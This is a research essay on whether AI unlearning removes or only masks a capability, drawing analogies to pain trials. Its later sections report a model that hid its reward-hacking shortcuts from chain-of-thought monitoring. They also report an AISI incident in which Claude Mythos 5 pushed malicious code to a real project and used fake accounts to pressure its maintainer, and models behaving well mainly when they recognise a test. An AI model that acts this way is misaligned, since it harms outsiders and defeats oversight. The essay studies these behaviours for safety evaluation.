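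How well filtering works thus depends on what it is meant to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works well for precise scientific facts because those appear in few documents. A model can't work out from general biology which mutations turned up in a particular experiment. They expect less from filtering against tendencies such as writing insults, which need no special knowledge, and earlier attempts to filter out toxic text gave mixed results. Hacking seems to fall between the two, because it uses some specialised facts but also skills that developers want their models to have. If programming skill alone is enough for an attack, a model could still carry it out after a developer had removed every text about hacking from its training data.

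### Supplying the missing knowledge later

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts, but none of the models withstood further training combined with supplied text.

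A model with a search tool can still find such text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so the model might add little. That is persuasive when the answer is in a single document, but less so when the user would need to find, understand and combine twenty papers, which a capable model could do for someone without the expertise. The same weakness can be useful when a model runs on a company's own servers, because the company could give only trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive material.

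Filters also miss some dangerous text and remove some harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if it removes text more readily and the developer uses more computation for pretraining, but more harmless text is then lost. Better classifiers would make fewer errors, but they wouldn't determine what counts as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that problem by using the WMDP questions as their target, but a company would have to decide how to separate medicine from weapons research.

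The developer would also have to decide what to filter out before training. Filtering is cheap, but a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to pay to train it again with a new filter. Moonshot avoided a new pretraining run by starting from Kimi K3, so its model kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking.

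## Making a capability hard to relearn: distillation and suppression during pretraining

A developer can't filter the training data of a model that has already been trained, and even a model trained on filtered data may relearn the missing subject with little further training. Two newer methods address these problems by making the unwanted ability harder to bring back. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a model that has undergone unlearning. DETER pretrains a model on filtered data and, at regular intervals, makes it worse at the filtered subject. A model trained with DETER relearns the subject far more slowly than one trained only on filtered data, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the difference.

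### The same outputs, a different speed of relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when unlearning gives exactly the right answers. They pretrained small models on both material to keep and material to forget. In one version, the models were to keep English and forget Korean, and in another, to keep addition and subtraction and forget multiplication and division. They also trained a control model on only the material to keep. They then trained a model that had learned everything to copy the control's outputs, the probabilities it gives to every possible next token, until the two models' outputs were nearly identical.

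When the researchers retrained both on the forgotten material, the copy learned it much faster than the control. A third model, trained from random parameters to copy the control, was about as slow as the control. All three gave almost the same outputs before the retraining, so the difference must come from the copies' starting parameters. This is direct evidence that a model can behave almost exactly like the control without the capability having been removed.

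### Starting again from random parameters

The third model suggests distillation as a remedy. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Companies already use this method to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method to a teacher, then distilled it into a student that started with random parameters. In a post about the work, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, they compare this to an algebra teacher who pretends not to know algebra, so the students don't learn any.

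The students resisted relearning better than their teachers on both the language and arithmetic tasks, with three unlearning methods. Some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. But students were less resistant when the teacher's unlearning was poor. For example, the student relearned arithmetic quickly after its teacher was unlearned with RMU. A student was also easy to retrain when its teacher had unlearned how to tell stories about trees.

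A teacher can leak knowledge to its student because its probabilities contain more information than the text it reads. Suppose a company has data centres in two towns and wants a model to forget the first. A harmless sentence names only the second town, but a teacher that knows about both will give the first a high probability too, and the student will learn from that. Removing every sentence that mentions the first town wouldn't prevent this, so the teacher has to suppress the fact even in harmless contexts.

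### Paying for resistance with computation

Distilling into a completely fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They call this method Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). It shrinks every parameter of the unlearned model and adds some random noise:

new parameter = (1 − α) × old parameter + α × β × noise

Here α sets the fraction of each parameter's old value to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.5, a parameter of 0.40 becomes 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19. The damaged copy then learns from the unlearned model it was copied from until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the material to keep. A larger α destroys more of what could help the model relearn the removed capability, but the repair takes longer.

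Lee and colleagues measured resistance on a scale from the unlearned model to one trained on filtered data:

resistance = (unlearned model's score − UNDO model's score) ÷ (unlearned model's score − filtered model's score)

All scores measure performance on the forgotten material after the same retraining. For example, if the unlearned model recovers to 80%, the filtered model reaches 40%, and the UNDO model reaches 60%, resistance is 50%. The retraining was so heavy that on arithmetic even the never-trained control reached 50% accuracy.

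On the language task, resistance rose roughly in line with the computation used. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. But a commenter on the post called the results underwhelming, because 50% resistance still took around 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch.

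The results were weaker on a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, to try to remove the knowledge measured by the WMDP questions. UNDO made relearning harder, but it lowered the general MMLU score by about 5% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they did too little repair. They distilled on 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used, compared with 20 to 35% in the smaller experiments.

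Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, draws a stronger conclusion in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. A network doesn't keep each ability in a separate place, so Lee doubts that anyone will find a way to remove one from a finished model without much compute. In Lee's view, a model has to lose much of its learned structure before removal is possible, and developers then have to check that the ability doesn't come back.

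Some evidence points against this. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. Unlearning that happened before a run's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1% survived the retraining, while later unlearning was usually reversible. This suggests that careful changes that take little compute can last. But some of the distilled students met a higher standard than surviving one kind of retraining, since they relearned as slowly as a never-trained control.

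### Training against medicine from the start

In the discussion of the distillation work, a commenter suggested using unlearning methods during pretraining, and another participant recalled that this might damage the model's general abilities. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi tried this in *DETER*, training models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the stand-in subject.

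A classifier ranked a large collection of educational web pages by how medical they were. Glarou and Jaggi removed the top-ranked documents, which made up 20% of the text, and pretrained on the rest. For suppression, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text after every 50 ordinary training steps. This added about 2% to the computation.

To measure how hard the capability was to relearn, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database. They counted the tokens each model needed to predict other PubMed papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered text. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached that level fastest. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. Token filtering here means Rathi and Radford's token removal.

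| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, recovery took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering, 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU, and 2.09 million after DETER. Larger models needed more tokens to recover after DETER, but slightly fewer after document filtering. DETER did little general damage. The largest DETER model predicted non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, although it was somewhat worse at biology questions than the document-filtered one.

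Suppression worked much better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to the 521-million-parameter model after pretraining, using the same medical documents. This increased the training needed to relearn the capability by only 6% over filtering alone, while DETER increased it more than thirteenfold.

### Slower than a model that never learned

If DETER had only removed medical knowledge, the model should have relearned it about as fast as a model that never had it. The filtered model is the closest available control, and it needed about a twentieth as much text as the DETER model. The missing medical documents can explain about 0.10 million tokens of the retraining, but not the other two million. Suppression must have added something that interferes with learning medicine. The DETER model therefore fails to match the control, as it also would if it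 had relearned twenty times faster than the control.

The models' predictions before fine-tuning also show that DETER did more than keep the model ignorant of medicine. Prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that comes next, averaged over a text. On PubMed papers, the largest filtered model, which was merely ignorant of medicine, had a loss 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, so it typically gave the right token a probability about 1.2 times lower. DETER raised the loss by 8.04, which made the probability about 3,100 times lower.

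*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar sign of suppression inside models after ordinary unlearning. A probe that read the models' activations was right only about 20% of the time on a task where guessing would give 50%. Reversing its answers would make it right about 80% of the time, so the information was still there. DETER's high loss, by contrast, shows that the model treats medical text unusually, but not that it has hidden medical knowledge, because a model can be confidently wrong about medical text without having learned the right answer.

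A bad starting score doesn't by itself make recovery slow, either. RMU raised the largest model's loss on PubMed by 4.05, but fine-tuning removed most of that almost at once. In their other tests, Glarou and Jaggi normally had the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, keep separate records of past steps for pretraining and suppression. When they used one shared record in the smallest model, the rise in medical loss went from 0.47 to 10.99, yet recovery took about the same amount of text, so a tester who looked only at starting scores would have wrongly thought the shared-record model much better protected.

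Glarou and Jaggi don't know why DETER slows relearning so much. They suggest checking whether the methods leave the models with different amounts of medical knowledge or with differently organised representations.

### Obstacles with and without knowledge behind them

A simpler experiment shows that relearning can slow down while the knowledge is still intact. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on an artificial language with four levels of grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the other half, but for much longer their activations still represented the dropped rules correctly, and the models could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a text.

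Luo and colleagues then resumed training on the full language and measured how long each level of rules took to return. The rules returned more slowly after longer fine-tuning, and this slowing began while the representations were still almost perfect. The fine-tuning had kept making the dropped rules less probable, so there was more to reverse. Even after short fine-tuning, the lowest level of rules took longer to relearn than a model with random parameters took to learn it. However, that level is very easy to learn from scratch, so relearning it can take longer than that without taking long. The relearning test also used only a single run.

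For the three higher levels, relearning speed was a better guide to what the model had kept. While the representations were intact, the fine-tuned model relearned these rules faster than a new model learned them, but it lost most of that advantage once the representations had decayed. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they pretrained a model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. Within the first 100 steps, the model stopped writing French well. It recovered immediately if they brought French back soon after that, but relearned it much less easily after longer fine-tuning.

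An obstacle to learning can also exist when the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, tried to make models resist learning facts about 20 invented authors they had never encountered. Many units in a language model pass their input through a function that is almost flat when the input is strongly negative, and a training step hardly changes a unit on the flat part. The researchers trained a disposable copy on some facts about the invented authors, noted which units responded most, and pushed those units in the original model towards the flat part. They then trained the treated model on other facts about the same authors.

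A model scored higher the shorter the piece of each answer it needed to complete the rest. During the parts of training when the models were still generally useful, a small Llama model's highest score was 50.1% without the treatment and 27.9% with it, while a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's was 98.5% without it and 98.4% with it. In a third model, some of the benefit came from a lower starting score rather than slower learning. The protection is therefore modest, but where it works, it can't be due to removal, because the model had nothing to remove.

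Fast relearning is easier to interpret than slow relearning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, as a child adopted abroad might. When later trained on German, models that had once learned it improved faster than controls whose first language had been English. The advantage was smallest when the researchers swapped the earliest layers with those of a model that had never learned German, so the original early layers probably held much of what survived. A treated model that learns more slowly than a fair control may have nothing left, or it may still have the knowledge but be unable to reach it because of an obstacle.

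*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares its models during relearning with a target, a never-trained control. One version stayed close to the control throughout. The paper suggests a simpler reason for another version's slower relearning: the method had moved the model's representations further from where they started, so they had further to return.

DETER's filter makes hidden medical knowledge less likely, since the model saw few medical documents in ordinary training. Glarou and Jaggi also tested suppression without the filter in their smallest model and found that it still slowed relearning. They warn that a larger model trained that way might have the capacity both to learn medicine from the ordinary steps and to suppress it. Such a model could relearn slowly and still contain much of what the developer wanted to keep out.

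### Twenty times a small number

Making a capability harder to relearn can be useful to a developer releasing an open-weight model, even if the capability isn't removed. But with DETER, relearning still takes little training in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens needed for recovery are about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the largest model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the recovery needed about 0.013 exaFLOPs. At the rental rate used in the protein study, that costs about four cents.

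The ratio of 20 is also rough. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model recovered in two or three steps, and one more step would have lowered the ratio to about 15. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once. Their filter caught 99% of medical documents in a test, but it missed some, as well as medical remarks in other documents. The filtered model therefore learned some medicine and may have recovered faster than a model that had never seen any. Token filtering removes many of those remarks, and DETER still needed about nine times as much fine-tuning to recover as the token-filtered model. It is unclear whether DETER's advantage would hold for much larger models or for dangerous subjects.

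These results are compatible with earlier evidence for filtering, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already been pretrained on filtered text. Reversing both safeguards took 0.15 million tokens, about 1.5 times as many as reversing document filtering alone, so RMU accounts for only about 0.05 million. Rathi and Radford found that reversing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as reversing RMU, but their RMU model had learned medicine in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, the model with circuit breaking alone had also trained on unfiltered text.

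The recovery measure also makes document filtering look weaker than it was. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi checked this by measuring the loss on correct answers to medical questions. In the 521-million-parameter model, document filtering had raised that loss by 1.37. After 0.12 million tokens of fine-tuning, the model predicted PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model did, but its loss on the medical answers was still 1.54 higher. When the DETER model caught up on the papers, its loss on the answers was still 2.32 higher. The gap was about the same for the token-filtered model, which had needed only about a ninth as much text to catch up.

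## When training or testing changes only the visible sign

Measures of a model's behaviour can mislead, much as the recovery measure did in the DETER experiments. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a model wrote much less about cheating, but its work showed more signs of cheating. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that newer versions of Anthropic's model Claude attacked outsiders far less often in simulated exercises but were more likely to suspect they were being tested.

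### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Safety researchers look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning, called the chain of thought. This reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, according to Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). One behaviour researchers look for is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model told to make a program faster might store the answers to the test cases in advance.

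Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Training can reduce such a penalty by making the model take fewer shortcuts or by making it write about them less. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They describe a small run outside any product, so they don't show how Gemini 4 Argon itself behaves.

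Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Neither figure measures how often the model took shortcuts, because the first counts words and the second is a proportion of the shortcuts taken. The best evidence on that comes from the solutions themselves, where features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

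Suppose the model initially took 100 shortcuts, mentioning 89 and leaving out 11. If the total then rose by 26%, to 126, it would have mentioned about 80 and left out 46. The number it left out would have roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth. Hacking-related words could still have fallen by much more than a tenth, because a shortcut counts as mentioned whether the reasoning discusses it at length or in a few words.

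Without the third figure, the other two could also reflect a real improvement. If the number of mentioned shortcuts had fallen by 61%, from 89 to 35, and 36.4% of the new total were silent, there would be 20 silent shortcuts and the total would have dropped from 100 to 55. Google could rule this out only because it had a measure that didn't depend on what the model wrote, much as the heart studies measured ischaemia separately from pain. Google's measure is indirect too, since a solution can look like a shortcut without being one.

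In a comparison run where Google's penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The penalty may not have caused the extra shortcuts, because ordinary training can also reward a shortcut that works. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has disclosed a similar mistake in training an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, an error exposed the chain of thought to the code that assigns rewards.

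### The July incident and its replays

AISI's case began with a real incident in July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise in which several models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

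Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the attempt failed and that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI also acknowledged that its choices in setting up the test had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

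During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access to find out how much this belief mattered. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model carry on with the task in some replays and asked it directly about the maintainer in others.

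With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25. Other models showed a smaller gap between answers and actions, and for some the gap nearly vanished when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. A tester who relied on Mythos 5's answers would have thought it much safer than it was.

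### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

The replays all concern one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 different simulated exercises. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's first use of this evaluation, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its chain of thought when it did not.

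| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery (%) | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
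| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows show that a score of zero can mean little by itself. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never attempted delivery, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so it might behave worse in an easier setting. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached its limit on how much text it could process before the exercise ended.

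The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the three newer Claude models, and the newer models gave the reasons a developer would hope for. One explanation is that Anthropic's later training made them less willing to attack outsiders. But they also raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model acts as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The other explanation is that the newer models recognised the test and would behave worse elsewhere. Both could be partly true.

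Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. They thought Opus 5.5's good behaviour in the replays might partly reflect its greater awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models, but disagrees with AISI about whether training or awareness explains the newer models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does list as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

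### What would separate the two explanations

If training made the newer models safer, they should still attack less when nothing suggests a test, but if they improved because they recognise tests, the attacks should return. The simplest check is to look only at runs in which a model wrote nothing about a test. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in its 300 runs, so unless it mentioned a test every time, it behaved well in some runs of this kind. Mythos 5 wrote nothing about a test in 98% of its runs and attacked in most of those. This comparison favours the training explanation.

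The weakness of that argument is that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have given it the idea in some cases. Studies of models' internal activity provide more direct evidence. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that such methods found signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of its test transcripts, although it had written nothing about this.

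Newer models show such signs too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for how often a model internally treated a situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. But that choice could be better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. As the post argues, Anthropic has offered few estimates of how much awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

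An experiment can measure that effect by changing what the model has reason to believe while keeping the task the same. peralice did this with two other Claude models in November 2026 (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The task was built to tempt a model into cheating. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

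| Model | Cheated without the line (%) | Cheated with the line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34 | 7 |

The newer model, Fable 5.2, cheated about three-fifths as often as the older one without the line announcing a test, and about an eighth as often with it. Much of the apparent progress when the line was present therefore came from the newer model's response to the announcement. The remaining progress may be real, but Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test without being told. Fable 5.2 did cheat in a further check, on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap.

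The post calls these results very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the main comparison uses a single task. The results also concern cheating, which may respond differently from attacks on strangers. Still, Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to the announcement, so a model can have clear evidence of a test and behave much as before. Counting how often the newer models in AISI's exercises suspected a test therefore can't show how much of their improvement depended on that suspicion. AISI could repeat its exercises with and without a similar announcement. But if Opus 5.5 stayed near zero in both versions, that could mean either that it behaves well regardless or that it recognised both as tests.

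### When a model thinks nothing is real

A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that treats its targets as simulated may attack when it would otherwise hold back. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. The results were fabricated, but the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

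Mythos 5's belief during the original incident was wrong, and its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was a simulated persona because a file showed that the project used an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use one too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but their evidence for this is indirect.

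One recommendation is that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real, because models sometimes believe this in real use. OpenAI found this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test, since it may have behaved well only because somebody was checking.

### The patient who can feel the stimulator

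When patients can feel the stimulator, some of the relief they report in a trial may come from expectation. That relief may continue at home, because they will usually feel the same tingling there. By contrast, a model that has recognised a test does behave well during it, but that behaviour may depend on a cue that is missing in ordinary use. The model is more like patients who report extra relief because their scores decide whether they get a permanent implant, since that incentive ends once they have the device.

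Google's run distorted the measurement differently, because the penalty acted on the report itself and the model didn't need to recognise anything. A clinic would have the same problem if it scolded patients for mentioning pain and then counted complaints.

For models, the nearest equivalent to the unfelt pulses of the Norwegian trial is a test that looks like ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that none of the models studied could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. If newer Claude models still attacked less than Mythos 5 in such tests, recognizing the test would be a poor explanation for the improvement. The study dates from April 2026, so testers would have to check again that the newer models can't tell the difference.

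## Which tests carry over from pain medicine to AI models, and which do not

Some checks that pain researchers use to judge stimulators work better on AI models than on patients, because a developer can copy a model, retrain it and build a version that never learned the dangerous material. Other checks are much less useful for models. For example, a stored model doesn't change over time, so retesting it after five years would reveal very little.

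### Two kinds of control

In the Norwegian trial, most of the improvement also occurred during the placebo periods, without the pulses. The rough equivalent of a placebo for unlearning is a copy of the original model given the same amount of training on unrelated text.

That comparison doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. To find out, the tester needs a control model that was never trained on that knowledge. Pain medicine has no equivalent, because nobody can produce the same patient without the injury, and healthy volunteers differ from patients in many other ways.

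Two copies of a model are identical until somebody treats one of them, so copying also avoids the small differences between patient groups that random assignment only reduces. But a never-trained control isn't a copy, because it comes from a separate training run, and training involves chance. The protein and DETER experiments used one run per condition, which is a little like a trial with one patient in each group, although training runs probably vary less than people do. Chance might explain a difference of a few points between conditions, but it is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

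Cost is the other obstacle. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) describes the retrained model as a common gold standard in privacy research, where testers compare its outputs or relearning time with those of the treated model. The paper proposes a method that doesn't need a retrained model, which could help a developer who has to show that someone's personal data no longer influences a model. A developer worried about weapons also wants to know how quickly a model that never learned the subject would pick it up, and finding out requires training such a model, even if only a small one.

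### Switching the treatment off

The most direct way to check whether a stimulator is masking pain is to turn it off. If the pain does not return for months, as happened with the five Korean patients, something other than masking must explain the relief.

Some AI safeguards can be switched off too. For example, a developer can disable an external filter and see what the model writes without it. A developer who kept the original file could also reverse any unlearning method exactly by restoring the old parameters, but this would not show whether the method had masked the knowledge or removed it. The old parameters contain the knowledge, so restoring them would bring it back in either case.

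Turning off a stimulator adds nothing to the patient that could cause pain. A fair equivalent for a model must likewise add no information about the subject the model was trained to forget. Rounding the model's parameters meets that condition, but further training may add such information, so recovery tests need a control.

Neuroscientists use a stricter version of the same test to find the molecules that store a memory. Lisman (2017), in *Criteria for identifying the molecular basis of the engram (CaMKII, PKMzeta)*, calls it the erasure test. After an animal learns something, the researcher gives it a drug that attacks the suspected molecule, then lets the drug clear. If the memory comes back, the drug had blocked only its expression. If it doesn't, the researcher still has to show that the same kind of memory can form again, because a drug that damaged the cells would also leave no memory.

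This test can easily mislead, as it did with a drug called ZIP. An injection seemed to erase animals' learned avoidance of a place, and the effect lasted long after the drug should have gone. Later work found that ZIP barely inhibited its supposed target in living cells and could be toxic. Lisman finds better evidence for a different molecule, CaMKII. In brain slices, a substance that interferes with CaMKII weakened connections that earlier stimulation had strengthened. The connections stayed weak after the researchers washed the substance away, and new stimulation could strengthen them again.

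The requirement that learning can happen again is also useful for models. After a clean removal, a model should learn the subject about as fast as a control model that was never trained on it. DETER's models fail this test because they learn medicine too slowly.

### Follow-up when nothing ages

In the Maastricht trial, the benefit took more than two years to disappear. The suspected causes of this kind of fading, including adaptation and worsening disease, have no counterpart in a stored model. The same file run with the same settings will give the same range of answers years from now as it does today, so a relapse requires a change to the model or to the way people use it.

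Follow-up of a model should therefore track changes to the model and its use instead of years elapsed. The important changes are further fine-tuning, rounding of the model's weights, a new search tool or a different group of users. The AI result closest to fading pain relief is that a small Llama model refused less often after one training run on harmless medical text. Where a pain trial measures how long relief lasts, testers can measure how much training a safeguard withstands. A new version of a model also needs its own tests, however recently the developer tested the old one.

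A safeguard can fail more often in total without getting any weaker. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that somebody who tries 1,000 times gets at least one harmful answer is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The failure rate here stays the same as failures accumulate, though a clinic that saw this pattern might suspect habituation. Users also share tricks for getting round refusals, which can raise the failure rate by changing the requests, even if the model hasn't changed.

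### Measuring the cause separately

Doctors could measure ischaemia separately from angina, and Google could check a model's solutions for shortcuts. But researchers usually have to look inside a model to measure what it knows separately from the answers it gives.

*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) tested 12 major methods of making image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes, forget a class. Jang used sparse autoencoders to find internal features specific to the forgotten class, then adjusted the model's activations along those features while it ran. For most of the methods, this restored much of the model's lost ability to recognize the class.

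Because these adjustments don't change the parameters, the model can't have relearned the class through training. But pushing a classifier towards the features of a class might produce the right label even if the class had been removed. The evidence would be strongest if the same push failed to produce that label in a classifier retrained without the class. Language models store a much wider range of things than image classes, so the share of methods that fail may differ for them.

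Doctors have long known what lactate from heart muscle means. Researchers have no equally well-understood sign of stored knowledge in a model, so a positive finding there is much stronger evidence than a negative one. For example, probes missed most of the knowledge that other tests later recovered from models treated with RMU.

In chronic pain, the nervous system may be both where a patient feels the pain and part of its cause, so calming sensitised neurons may remove part of the cause. Unlearning also alters the place where the knowledge is stored, but the results with RMU show that this doesn't necessarily erase the knowledge.

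### Counting failures and repairs

Pain studies that leave out patients whose devices were removed make relief look more lasting than it is. A test of a model can mislead in the same way if it leaves out runs that ended early or successful recovery attempts. AISI avoided this by reporting how many of Claude Opus 4.8's runs reached a processing limit.

Pain researchers and AI testers should summarize their results differently. For a pain treatment, an average over everyone who received an implant is fair, because each patient's relief counts equally. For an open-weight model, one successful recovery may matter more than 99 failures, because whoever finds the method can publish it or share the retrained model. Testers should therefore report the most successful attempt and the number of attempts. They should also make the same number of attempts on the control, because the best of many noisy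 results is partly luck.

Test reports should also record repairs. A good pain score after several rounds of reprogramming, or after an operation to move a slipped lead, reflects those repairs as well as the original implant. A chatbot's low rate of harmful answers may similarly depend on filters that the company keeps updating, staff who watch for misuse and repeated safety fine-tuning. Readers need to know which version the testers used, which safeguards were running and what the company had repaired since the previous test.

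This kind of upkeep works only while the developer controls the model. A developer can't repair copies that other people have downloaded the way a clinic can treat a returning patient. For an open-weight model, the relevant test result is therefore the one obtained without upkeep.

### Relief, and people who want the ability back

Masking can be a complete success in medicine. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Trying to Unlearn* makes this point about phobias. If a patient no longer panics at the sight of a spider, it hardly matters to the therapist whether the old association has changed or a new one has formed. The same article warns researchers to be careful about drawing strong conclusions from such results, because they need to know which of the two happened.

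The same is true of most pain relief, and often of refusals by a chatbot running on a company's servers. Problems arise when people treat a claim about a model's behaviour as a claim about what the model contains. A model's refusals can justify offering it as an online service, but they are a poor reason to publish its weights.

Another difference is that some people try to recover a model's dangerous abilities, and they can choose their method after reading how the safeguard works. Nobody tries to bring a patient's pain back, so a pain trial can reasonably test a treatment in ordinary life. A test of an open-weight model also has to include deliberate retraining by someone with suitable text, some money and plenty of patience.

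### Learned fear as a rival model

For some purposes, research on how new learning reduces a fear that an animal learned earlier is a better comparison than spinal cord stimulation. Unlearning and safety fine-tuning train a model further, whereas a stimulator acts on a nervous system with electricity.

In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then receives a shock, until it freezes whenever it hears the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone repeatedly without the shock, and the freezing stops. Psychologists call this extinction. An older theory, the Rescorla–Wagner model, represents the association by a single strength, V. In its simplest form, each trial changes it according to

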